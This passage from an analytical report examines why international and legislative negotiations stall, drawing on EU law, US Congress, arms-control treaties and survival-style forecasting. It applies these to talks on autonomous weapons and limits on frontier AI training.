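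Even if the finding of no effect is correct, it may not carry over to treaty bodies. Golub points out that countries must accept existing European law before joining the EU, and that current members must approve them. New members are therefore likely to resemble the old ones, and by Tsebelis's theory such newcomers add little delay. The CCW, by contrast, doesn't select its members for agreement on autonomous weapons.

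### Eighteen years on one directive

EU law forbids employers from discriminating on the basis of religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. On 2 July 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to extend that protection to areas such as education, social protection and access to goods and services (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment*, 2025). Adopting it requires unanimity.

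According to Devuyst (2025), the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of unanimity. After strong protests, it reversed the decision in July. In a letter to ministers, it explained that the Parliament and "a large majority of Member States" supported the proposal, and that it had listed the directive among the priority files in its 2026 work programme.

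The proposal's new status changed no votes. The European Disability Forum's *Good news on Equal Treatment Directive* names Germany, Italy and Czechia as the most recent opponents. Denmark, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025, could not propose a new compromise because three governments still had reservations, according to EPR's *Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU fails to draft a new compromise*. Devuyst considered adoption unlikely. By the end of 2025, the proposal had been pending for seventeen and a half years.

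The directive survived for so long partly because EU proposals do not expire when voters elect a new Parliament. As with the treaty on fissile material, listing it as a priority and reporting on it regularly has not brought a decision closer. Its opponents have also changed over time, so an election in one blocking country may not be enough to end the deadlock.

A switch to majority voting may not be enough by itself to release such files. The 1987 reform moved many subjects from unanimity to majority voting, partly for this purpose. If it had worked, the Council would have suddenly adopted a large number of old proposals. But Golub found that the directives it adopted that year had been pending for a shorter time than those adopted in any other year of the period. The test is imperfect, since many of the old proposals were already open to majority voting.

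### Gridlock in Washington

In the United States, a bill needs the House of Representatives, the Senate and normally the president's signature, and most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate. The political scientist David Mayhew counted major laws after 1946 and concluded that Congress passed about as many under divided control as when one party held the presidency and both chambers. Sarah Binder objected that this count leaves out everything Congress tried and failed to pass. A list of signed treaties similarly leaves out negotiations that produced no treaty.

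In *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96* (1999), Binder compared what Congress passed with what was on its agenda:

1. She listed the legislative issues that *The New York Times* discussed in its unsigned editorials during each two-year Congress.
2. She checked whether Congress and the president had enacted a law on each issue by the end of that Congress.
3. She divided the number of failures by the number of issues.

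The measure depends on the judgement of one newspaper, but it counts failures that other measures miss. Binder found that gridlock is worse when different parties control Congress and the presidency, when there are fewer moderates, and when the House and Senate want different things. The last finding fits veto player theory, because two chambers with similar majorities act almost like a single veto player. In later work she found that deadlock had grown over half a century and at times affected about three quarters of the most prominent issues.

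If an issue had a three-quarters chance of failing in each Congress, it would have a 42 percent chance of remaining unresolved after three Congresses, or six years, and would take eight years to resolve on average. This assumes the chance of success is the same in every Congress. The wait for old issues is probably longer, because the easier ones get resolved first.

### Why shutdowns end

When Congress fails to fund the government, agencies without money have to stop all but essential work. The three longest of these shutdowns through 2025 lasted 21, 35 and 43 days. A deadlock over an ordinary bill can last for decades, because existing law stays in force and legislators don't have to answer for missed payments.

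The 43-day shutdown ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025. Senate Democrats refused to pass a funding bill without an extension of health insurance subsidies. By November, hundreds of thousands of federal employees were missing pay, food aid was late and regulators had ordered airlines to cut flights. Eight senators who normally voted with the Democrats agreed to fund the government in return for a promise of a vote on the subsidies. The extension failed in December.

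The 43-day US government shutdown of 2025 resembled a war of attrition in which waiting does a lot of harm. One side conceded, but the disagreement over health insurance remained, and the deal funded most agencies only until the end of January 2026. The harm from waiting can force a decision without bringing the parties closer to agreement. This pressure is weaker when funding lapses for only one department, so a shutdown can last longer than 43 days.

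### Two attempts to legislate on AI

The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act sets obligations according to how risky a use of AI is, and bans a few uses. To pass, it needed a qualified majority in the Council and the agreement of the Parliament.

| Step | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Council agrees its position | 6 December 2022 | 1.6 years |
| Parliament agrees its position | 14 June 2023 | 2.1 years |
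| Council and Parliament strike a deal | 8 December 2023 | 2.6 years |
| Council gives final approval | 21 May 2024 | 3.1 years |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3.3 years |

The Council took 594 days to agree its position, close to the 581-day median that Häge found for subjects where the Parliament had just gained an equal say. The Council was therefore not unusually slow, even though the technology was unfamiliar.

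The EU's voting rule probably mattered near the end of the AI Act negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Together they have almost half of the EU's population, but blocking a law takes at least four governments, so they could not have stopped the Act alone. In February 2024, all the member governments endorsed the final text. Under unanimity, any one of the three could have held out for longer or demanded more. Like the Council of Europe's convention, the Act excludes military uses.

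Members of Congress have been trying to pass general rules on AI for longer. In April 2019 they introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large companies assess the effects of automated decisions, and they reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. A bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024, but that Congress ended without passing a general AI law.

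In 2025 the dispute shifted to whether the federal government should stop states from passing their own AI rules. On 22 May the House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. Leaders failed to revive the idea in the annual defence bill that December, and President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. The White House published its recommendations for a federal law in March 2026, almost seven years after the first bill.

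Congress can act on narrower questions. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which almost nobody in Congress had opposed. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. How gridlocked Congress appears therefore depends on what a forecaster counts as an AI law.

The American process has more points at which a bill can be blocked, and it has been slower, as veto player theory predicts, but two cases can't establish the cause. Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law, so ministers and the Parliament worked on one text, while American legislators introduced many competing bills. The Commission also tends not to propose laws that have no chance of passing. About 10 percent of its proposals fail, according to Häge, compared with 46 percent of the trade talks that Konken studied.

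### What carries over to treaty talks

The finding that each additional veto slows decisions probably carries over best to AI negotiations, because it fits Miettinen and Vanberg's commitment model, in which the need for unanimous consent causes delay. The size of the effect does not carry over, because governments kept unanimity for the subjects they cared about most, such as tax and discrimination, and the disagreement that made them keep the veto also caused part of the delay. The CCW's consensus rule raises the same problem, since states that want to be able to block arms rules have a reason to prefer that forum.

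Majority voting also achieves more in a legislature than in treaty negotiations. A government outvoted in the EU Council still has to obey the law, and courts can enforce it, whereas a CCW vote against Russia and the United States would bind neither of them. EU governments had to agree unanimously to give up their vetoes, and the CCW's parties could likewise abandon consensus only by consensus.

Elections are a second difference. American voters elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two years. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again, though they may face fewer opponents. Treaty talks keep their drafts when governments change, but a new government in one country leaves every other objector in place.

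An approaching election can also delay international agreements. *Negotiating under political uncertainty*, an analysis of more than 14,000 EU proposals from 1976 to 2006, found that governments were less likely to reach agreement when a national election was pending, especially in a large member state. The mandate the CCW's parties agreed in November 2026 gives the experts until the end of 2028 to finish their text, and the next American presidential election is in November 2028.

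## Can outside options, deadlines or shocks end a deadlock?

Governments have ended several deadlocks on weapons by moving talks out of the body where they were stuck. They agreed treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, each within fifteen months of restarting talks, and adopted a blocked arms trade treaty in five days by putting it to a vote. Some of the biggest military powers stayed out of all four treaties. Deadlines and accidents have been less effective, mostly hastening agreements that no powerful state was determined to stop.

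### Four treaties that left a consensus forum

In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed on tighter limits for antipersonnel mines, although many governments wanted a ban. That October, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by challenging them to return at the end of 1997 to sign a ban treaty. They adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and 121 states signed it in December. *An Agenda for Action* urges states to take the same approach to autonomous weapons.

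The organisers of the Ottawa process let states join the first meeting only if they had endorsed a draft declaration calling for a ban on anti-personnel mines, and let them work on the final text only if they had promised to negotiate a treaty by the end of 1997. Others could attend only as observers.

Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It announced its own talks on the last day of the CCW conference in November 2006, after objectors there had blocked a mandate to negotiate on these weapons. Forty-six states committed to a ban in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 adopted the treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008. A core group of governments redrafted the text after each meeting instead of following the usual UN practice of keeping every proposal in square brackets. In Geneva in 2026, that practice gave opponents many weaker wordings to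 choose from.

States negotiated the nuclear weapons ban through the UN General Assembly after a 2015 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without consensus. Most of the Assembly's members voted to start work on new law, and in December 2016 the Assembly called a conference to negotiate a ban. Delegates adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained, so a consensus rule would have blocked its adoption.

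Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, ended a deadlock by staying within the United Nations and changing only the voting rule. A conference working by consensus failed to agree in July 2012, and a second failed on 28 March 2013 when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

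| Treaty | Where talks had stalled | Rule in the new process | From new start to adoption | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | CCW | Two thirds, never used | 11 months (1996–97) | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | CCW | Two thirds, never used | 15 months (2007–08) | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Arms Trade Treaty | UN conference | General Assembly vote | 5 days (2013) | Russia, India; the United States signed but never ratified |
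| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | NPT conferences | Two thirds, used | 7 months (2016–17) | All nine nuclear-armed states |

It is difficult to say how much time these states saved, because most of the talks they left never finished. The CCW still has no ban on antipersonnel mines, 29 years after the Ottawa group adopted one, so the saving for mines is at least 29 years. Only the states that wanted the ban saved that time, since the others never had to accept it. The CCW's parties kept discussing cluster munitions until November 2011, when they failed to agree on a weaker protocol that the United States supported. By then the separate convention was more than three years old, and many of its members helped to reject the protocol because it would have permitted weapons they had already banned.

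Human Rights Watch attributes the speed of the mine, cluster munition and nuclear ban processes to a shared aim, voting, clear deadlines and wide participation. All three processes had all four features, at least in part, so comparing them cannot show which one mattered. It is doubtful that voting sped up the mine and cluster munition talks, since nobody called a vote, though the possibility of one may have helped, as it seems to in the EU Council. Choosing participants who already agreed on the aim probably did more. The Arms Trade Treaty comes closer to isolating the effect of the voting rule. Two conferences failed to reach consensus, but five days after the second one ended, the General Assembly adopted its text by vote. The Assembly included every state that could attend the conference.

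That result depended on which states objected. Iran, North Korea and Syria were not leading arms exporters, so the treaty could work fairly well without them. In Geneva, the states objecting to rules on autonomous weapons include two of those the rules are most meant to restrain.

The record also leaves out forum shifts that failed or never started. States that wanted tougher rules on bombing towns and cities negotiated outside the CCW from 2019 and produced a non-binding political declaration in November 2022. The United States endorsed it, but might not have endorsed a treaty. Human Rights Watch published its call to leave the CCW that same month, but four years later the governments that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons were still negotiating in Geneva and making repeated concessions on wording.

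### Are treaties without the leading powers worth having?

Supporters of these treaties argue that they change how even states that reject them use weapons. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* says they have "dramatically altered even the behavior of nonsignatories". Computer Weekly reported that Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that the rules on mines and chemical weapons save lives even though some states never ratified them.

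The effect on members is easier to measure. By 2022, according to Human Rights Watch, the mine ban had led to the destruction of more than 55 million mines. Members of the cluster munitions convention had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks, and no member had been reported using the weapons since the convention was adopted. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British charity Mines Advisory Group.

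The war in Ukraine has been the hardest test of the mine ban treaty and has weakened it. Russia, which never joined, has used mines widely. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all left the treaty, citing regional security, and Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty's terms do not allow (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). The United States, which like Russia has joined neither the mine ban nor the cluster munitions convention, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed to send antipersonnel mines in 2024.

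The treaty still has 162 members. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or wounded 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, and about half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined. Critics are right that the ban has failed where people most need it, though supporters are also right that it works where governments accept it. The two sides disagree over whether reluctant governments would have accepted anything better. In 1996 the alternative was the CCW's weaker protocol, which did not end the use of mines either.

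The main question for autonomous weapons is whether restraint by some states is useful when others show none. It was useful for mines, because a country that clears its own fields protects its people whatever Russia does. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would similarly protect civilians in wars its members fight. But its members would give up weapons that an enemy might keep, and the five European withdrawals from the mine ban treaty suggest that governments near such an enemy will reconsider. Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise than mines, because a mine injury is visible for a lifetime, whereas someone looking at a wrecked car can't easily tell whether a person or a computer chose it as the target.

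In reply to the complaint that the states developing autonomous weapons would stay away, Human Rights Watch points out that more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in Norway's process, and argues that a strong treaty would set a standard for the rest. On the nuclear ban it goes further, arguing that the absence of the nuclear-armed states removed opposition to ambitious provisions. That is surely true, but their absence also explains why the treaty has not removed a single warhead. The effect of a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably fall between those of the cluster munitions and nuclear treaties, and would depend a lot on whether large buyers and second-tier producers joined.

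A separate process could also start inside the United Nations. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, pointed out that the General Assembly's 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons were open to every state, not just the 128 in the CCW. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the other main venue, the REAIM conferences on responsible military AI, has no authority to make law.

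### Frontier AI and the small-group strategy

The case for going ahead without the leading powers is much weaker for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. If the fear is that one very powerful system could cause a global catastrophe, a treaty among a hundred states that train no such systems would do little to reduce the risk, because a single developer outside it could still build one.

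*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it estimates that the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction.

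They therefore propose starting with the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, which would form an executive council and could add other powerful states later. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations (a measure of the total computing used) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Inspectors would monitor any cluster of chips larger than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Other countries would get security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses if they joined, and might face sanctions if they refused.

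The Ottawa process also started with a small group and widened, but Canada began with willing countries and hoped to shame the powerful ones into joining. Scher and colleagues would begin with the powerful countries and use their influence to press everyone else to join. The closest precedent for their approach is the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated among themselves and most other countries then joined. France and China refused, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The ban was still valuable because most of the fallout had come from countries that signed, but a limit on frontier AI might fail if two such countries refused to join.

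Incentives can help bring more countries into an agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and arms exports. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, helps its members with civilian nuclear power, and the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban supports peaceful uses of chemistry. The IAEA also reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. A similar AI body could give the leading powers extra weight while offering benefits to other countries.

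Countries that join late have to accept terms others wrote, and some never join. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bans them for all other members. India and Pakistan now have nuclear weapons, and Israel is believed to have them.

A small group has fewer vetoes, but the two that remain belong to the governments with the most to lose from a limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Some smaller states have leverage, because a Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips and Taiwanese factories make most of those chips. These states could in theory slow frontier AI by withholding the machines and chips, but they depend on American protection and are unlikely to try it against Washington's wishes.

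### Agreements with an end date

Governments may give way sooner on terms that will not bind them for long. Bearce and colleagues examined expiry dates as a possible cause of shorter negotiations and found that short-term agreements took half as long to negotiate as the rest.

The size of the effect is plausible. In the simplest version of Fearon's war of attrition, a permanent deal worth 1 a year more to the winner produced an average stall of five years. If the deal lasts only five years, and both sides expect to bargain again when it ends, the prize for winning falls from 10 to about 3.9 and the average stall falls to about two years.

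Like the lists of trade deals, however, the sample includes only agreements that governments concluded, so it can't show that an end date would rescue talks that would otherwise fail. Governments also lose some of the time they save, because each expiry leads to a new negotiation. If the parties negotiate for one year in every five, they may spend as long negotiating over two decades as they would have spent on a permanent treaty.

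A fixed-term arms control treaty can become permanent or lapse. The NPT's drafters gave it an initial term of 25 years, partly because some countries without nuclear weapons did not want to commit permanently, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, a 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had an initial term of ten years, which the two governments extended once, by five years. Russia then suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired without a replacement.

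Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies this to AI. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power used to train AI, and considers how the cap should end. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that stated the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole agreement would lapse. Most only said how an unhappy member could leave.

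Finke recommends the following:

- The agreement runs for five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap.
- If members can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.
- A member can withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The notice period for withdrawal is based on how fast a rival could catch up. A country outside the agreement might get enough chips to match the leaders and start building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so members need to be free to respond within that time. Roughly 70 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. The clause should reassure American or Chinese officials who worry about being trapped, and that might shorten the talks.

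But the proposal also postpones the hardest question, as governments did when they left pathogen sharing to an annex of the pandemic agreement, and that annex is now late. Finke concedes that with a simple time limit, developers could spend the final years preparing to scale up, and companies would have an obvious date to lobby around. A state that refuses to agree in the CCW keeps binding rules from starting, but under Finke's plan it could end them if every member has to consent to an extension. A government that expected to want the rules gone in five years could sign readily, so the talks might be quick and the agreement short-lived.

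### Deadlines

A deadline works when missing it has consequences. When a labour contract expires, work often continues on the old terms, so neither side has to hurry. In one sample of Israeli labour contracts, 86 percent of renewals came after the old contract had expired, with an average delay of 213 days. Treaty negotiators also missed their deadlines for the Doha Round, fisheries subsidies, plastics and the pandemic agreement, and in each case they kept negotiating as before.

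The Ottawa and Oslo groups met their deadlines, and Human Rights Watch says the dates helped them finish. It seems at least as likely that the groups could set ambitious dates because they already agreed. The high seas talks are a better example of a deadline helping a group with mixed views. The General Assembly met its 2015 deadline, but that deadline covered only the decision to start negotiating.

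Deadlines can even cause delay when each side is too optimistic about its own prospects, as *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* describes. Early in a negotiation, the upper hand is worth little because the party that has it may soon lose it. Just before a deadline, whoever has the upper hand will keep it until the end and can demand a lot. Both sides may therefore prefer to wait, because each expects to have the upper hand by then.

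A deadline can delay agreement when each side expects to have the upper hand once it arrives. Suppose two parties are dividing 10, and whichever has the upper hand at the deadline will get 8 and the other 2. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of getting the 8, each expects 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2, or 6.2. Together they expect 12.4, and no division of 10 can satisfy both. They will settle early only if they would lose more than 2.4 between them by waiting. Elections have the same effect when each side thinks the next government will be friendlier to its position. A delegation that expects a friendlier US administration therefore has a reason to hold back concessions until after the November 2028 election.

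### Accidents and other shocks

The nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, while fallout drifted over Europe. Five months later, on 26 September, IAEA members adopted two conventions. One obliges governments to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how they will help each other. The notification convention took effect in October 1986.

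Few multilateral treaties have moved so quickly, and the accident was not the only reason. IAEA experts had written voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years, so drafters had texts to work from. Warning a neighbour also requires little of a government. The convention on notification left accidents with nuclear weapons to voluntary reporting, much as the Council of Europe's convention on AI left out national defence. Common standards for reactor safety were harder to agree because they affected how countries ran their power industries, and governments did not adopt a convention on them until June 1994, eight years after the explosion.

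Other shocks did less. UN delegates were drafting a convention on terrorism when the attacks of 11 September 2001 took place, but the talks still stalled within months. After the outbreak of Covid-19, governments took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement. Both shocks made agreement more urgent but did not change what the parties disagreed about.

A shock can also change the position of a treaty's supporters instead of its opponents. Israel used cluster munitions widely in Lebanon in the summer of 2006, a few months before the CCW's review conference. Several states still opposed a negotiating mandate, but the supporters, led by Norway, became willing to go ahead without them. Shocks can also push governments away from an agreement, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did with the mine ban.

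For AI, this suggests that an accident would most quickly produce rules on reporting incidents and helping victims, especially if someone had already drafted them. A cap on training is more like the reactor standards. After a military incident with an autonomous weapon, the victims' allies might well want a ban, while rivals of the country that owned the weapon might well want one like it.

### A stalemate that hurts both sides

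The political scientist I. William Zartman gave the best-known account of when parties in a conflict become ready to settle. In *Ripe for Resolution* (1985) and later work, he argued that serious negotiations begin when both sides are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", where neither can win by escalating and the deadlock is painful for both, though not necessarily equally. Each side must also see a way out, meaning it senses that the other is willing to look for a solution too. A recent or approaching catastrophe can make the stalemate more painful.

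Zartman said this condition is necessary for a settlement but does not guarantee one. He was also writing mainly about wars, where the harm of continuing is obvious. A common criticism is that analysts recognise a ripe moment only after the parties have settled, which would make the theory useless for forecasting. Zartman replied that ripeness depends on the parties' own perception, which an observer can look for in what leaders say and do. Pain can also make leaders less willing to settle, when they have already sacrificed a great deal and decide that they have to win.

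The CCW talks fail his test on the first condition, because the stalemate hurts only the states that want a treaty.

Competition over frontier AI could come closer to hurting both the American and Chinese governments if each came to think that racing was dangerous and that it could not pull far enough ahead to be safe. A few statements point that way. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to Finke. In Zartman's terms, they felt some of the pain but saw no way out. But they run companies, and neither government has said anything as clear.

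### When a party gains from delay

An outside option can also prolong a deadlock if it belongs to the side that wants no deal. In weapons talks, that side's position may even improve while it waits. Human Rights Watch makes this point about autonomous weapons. Each year of talks in the CCW gives developers more time to refine and sell the technology, and each year's sales make a ban more expensive for them.

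Objectors can also block progress inside an existing arrangement. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, update their lists by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates. The United States used an outside option in 2024, when it began coordinating new controls on advanced chip technology and quantum computers directly with like-minded countries. This was possible because a few allies made most of the equipment.

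Leaving is harder when the stalled talks still seem to be moving. Some governments told Human Rights Watch privately in 2022 that a separate treaty process would look like bad faith, because they had spent years asking the CCW to act and it had just received new proposals. Human Rights Watch replied that states can do both, and that the principles the CCW's parties agreed in 2019 describe the CCW as "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others. The November 2026 mandate renews the dilemma. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would now have to go elsewhere, but a foreign ministry that prefers to wait can point to two more years of scheduled drafting. A state that wants no treaty can therefore benefit from making a small concession, because it keeps the others in the talks.

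Delay may also make an agreement impossible. Scher and colleagues warn that a limit on frontier AI is easiest to check now, while chips are expensive and come from a few suppliers. If more countries learn to make chips, or developers need fewer of them, inspectors may no longer be able to find every large project. Both sides should ordinarily settle sooner as delay becomes more harmful, but the harm here is losing the chance of an agreement, which is no loss to a government that does not want one.

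## What do the records imply for the AI talks?

The most detailed earlier forecast of an AI agreement based on past treaties is Oliver Guest's, published by the think tank Rethink Priorities in 2023. Guest estimated that the United States and China would take about four years to agree on limits to AI training, if their talks eventually succeed. Records that include unfinished talks suggest longer waits. They suggest that the CCW talks on autonomous weapons have roughly a one in ten chance of producing a binding text by the end of 2028, and Russian and American opposition probably makes the real chance lower.

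### Four years, if the talks succeed

Guest's proposed agreement would ban training runs that seem likely to produce powerful AI systems with aims their makers did not intend. Members would verify each other's compliance and keep AI chips away from countries outside the agreement. Guest estimated how long governments would need to negotiate the agreement by taking a weighted average of five reference classes.

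| Past agreements | Weight | Average length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Inspection agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

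The weighted average is about 4.5 years. The inspection agreements, which the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of members without nuclear weapons, contribute 1.9 of those years, though they have only a fifth of the weight. Without them, the average would be 3.3 years.

The five averages also cover different periods. Guest counted from the start of formal negotiations to signature for the two classes of nuclear arms agreements, and from the first written proposal to signature for the two multilateral classes. For inspection agreements, Guest counted from when a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to when its inspection agreement took effect, which probably explains part of why that average is long.

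The classes overlap as well. SALT 1, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet strategic weapons, belongs to both the first and second classes, and every agreement in the last class is also in the one above it. Guest acknowledged that this overlap makes the combined data look less spread out than they are. Even so, 90 percent of the combined distribution fell between 2.1 and 9.4 years, a wide range around the average.

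Guest then shortened the estimate to four years, with a 90 percent interval of two to eight, mainly because frightened governments would hurry. Language models might also help negotiators find compromises, and researchers could do preparatory work in advance. But limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles, and new treaties seem to have become rarer since the Cold War, which could make talks longer. Guest counts the four years from a "risk awareness moment", when officials and the public in both countries become so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible. In 2023, Guest thought this had not yet happened.

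The four years apply only to talks that would eventually succeed. Guest put the chance of such talks at about 40 percent, given a risk awareness moment and a determined campaign for the agreement. Guest got this figure by multiplying a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to seek from China by a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China would follow. Both numbers are Guest's own judgement.

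The forecast's midpoint of four years and its interval of two to eight years fit well with the roughly lognormal distribution Guest imagined, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of slow cases.

| Years after the risk awareness moment | Signed, if the talks are bound to succeed | Signed, allowing for talks that never happen or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
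| 6 | 83% | 33% |
| 8 | 95% | 38% |

Quoting only the four-year figure would therefore be misleading. By Guest's numbers, the chance of a signed agreement four years after the alarm is one in five, and it never rises above 40 percent.

### Counting the talks that have not ended

Guest's five classes contain only agreements that governments reached. A forecaster can also account for negotiations that haven't produced an agreement by estimating the hazard, the chance per year that an open negotiation produces one. Lecture notes by Rodríguez derive the standard estimate, which here is the number of agreements divided by the total years of observation across all the negotiations.

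Suppose five negotiations each reached agreement after three years. That makes five agreements in 15 years of negotiation, so the hazard is 5/15, or 0.33 a year, and the average wait is three years. Now suppose three more negotiations are still open after 30, 25 and 13 years, roughly the ages of the stalls over fissile material and terrorism and of the CCW's work on autonomous weapons. They add 68 years and no agreements, so the hazard falls to 5/83, or 0.06 a year, and the average wait rises to almost 17 years.

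Leaving out unfinished cases causes a larger error when they make up more of the data, according to *Survival Analysis*, a teaching page that uses medical examples. Treating the three open negotiations as if they had just reached agreement would also be wrong, and would give a hazard of 8/83, or 0.10.

The estimate of 0.06 a year is rough. *Basic Quantities and Models* (Rocke 2024) shows that the precision of such an estimate, relative to its size, depends only on the number of finished cases, and there are only five here. The plausible range is about 0.025 to 0.145 a year, or an average wait of 7 to 40 years. Another decade of deadlock at the Conference on Disarmament would lower the estimate without making it more precise relative to its size.

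Rodríguez adds that the method is optimal only if the hazard is constant. Evidence from EU laws and stalled treaties suggests that it falls with age. If so, 0.06 is an average of a higher rate for young negotiations and a lower one for old ones, and it is too high for talks that are already 13 years old.

If the hazard h is constant, the chance that a negotiation ends within s years is 1 − exp(−h × s). For the autonomous weapons talks, a hazard of 0.06 per year gives an 11 percent chance of ending within two years.

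### Forecasting from age alone

One can also forecast how long something will last from its age alone. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a 2000 paper by the physicist Carlton Caves, retells how the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott came up with the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Gott saw no reason to think he was visiting at a special moment, so he assumed he was equally likely to be at any point in the Wall's lifetime. That gave him a 50 percent chance of being in the middle half of it. If he was a quarter of the way through, the Wall had 24 years left, and if he was three quarters of the way through, it had two years and eight months. The Wall came down 20 years later, in 1989.

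Under the general rule, something t years old has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more years. The CCW's work on autonomous weapons began in November 2013, so at about 13 years old it has a 13/15, or 87 percent, chance of lasting at least two more. Gott's reasoning about the Berlin Wall would give the talks an even chance of ending between 4 and 39 years from now.

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, a sequel to the earlier paper, Caves (2008) argued that the rule is true but useless in the form Gott justified. If someone picks an ongoing event at random without knowing its age, it is equally likely to be at any stage. Once the age is known, however, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six pet dogs, all more than ten years old, that it would not reach twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance,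 and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

Caves concluded that the rule is the best available guide only when nobody can identify a time scale. A dog's life has an obvious one, while treaty talks have weaker ones, such as the CCW's two-year mandate and its review conferences every five years or so. A forecaster can use these to work out when a decision could come, but not whether it will.

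The rule has a better justification for talks with an unknown hazard. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, assumes that the hazard is constant but unknown, with every value from zero to some maximum K equally likely. Averaged over these values, the chance of surviving t years is close to 1/(K × t) once t is large. The chance of surviving s more years is then about 1/(K × (t + s)) divided by 1/(K × t), which is t/(t + s), Gott's formula. This chance rises with t even if nobody's position hardens, as with the flexible and stubborn negotiators described earlier.

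Ord's argument works only if the hazard might be extremely close to zero. That is reasonable for treaty talks, because some may never end.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) reaches the same formula for events that have not happened yet and extends it to events that have. If S events occurred in T years of observation, the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T) to the power −(S + 1). With five agreements in 83 years, the chance of at least one in two more years of negotiating is 13 percent, slightly more than the 11 percent from the simple hazard. The formula allows for the true rate being higher or lower than the estimate.

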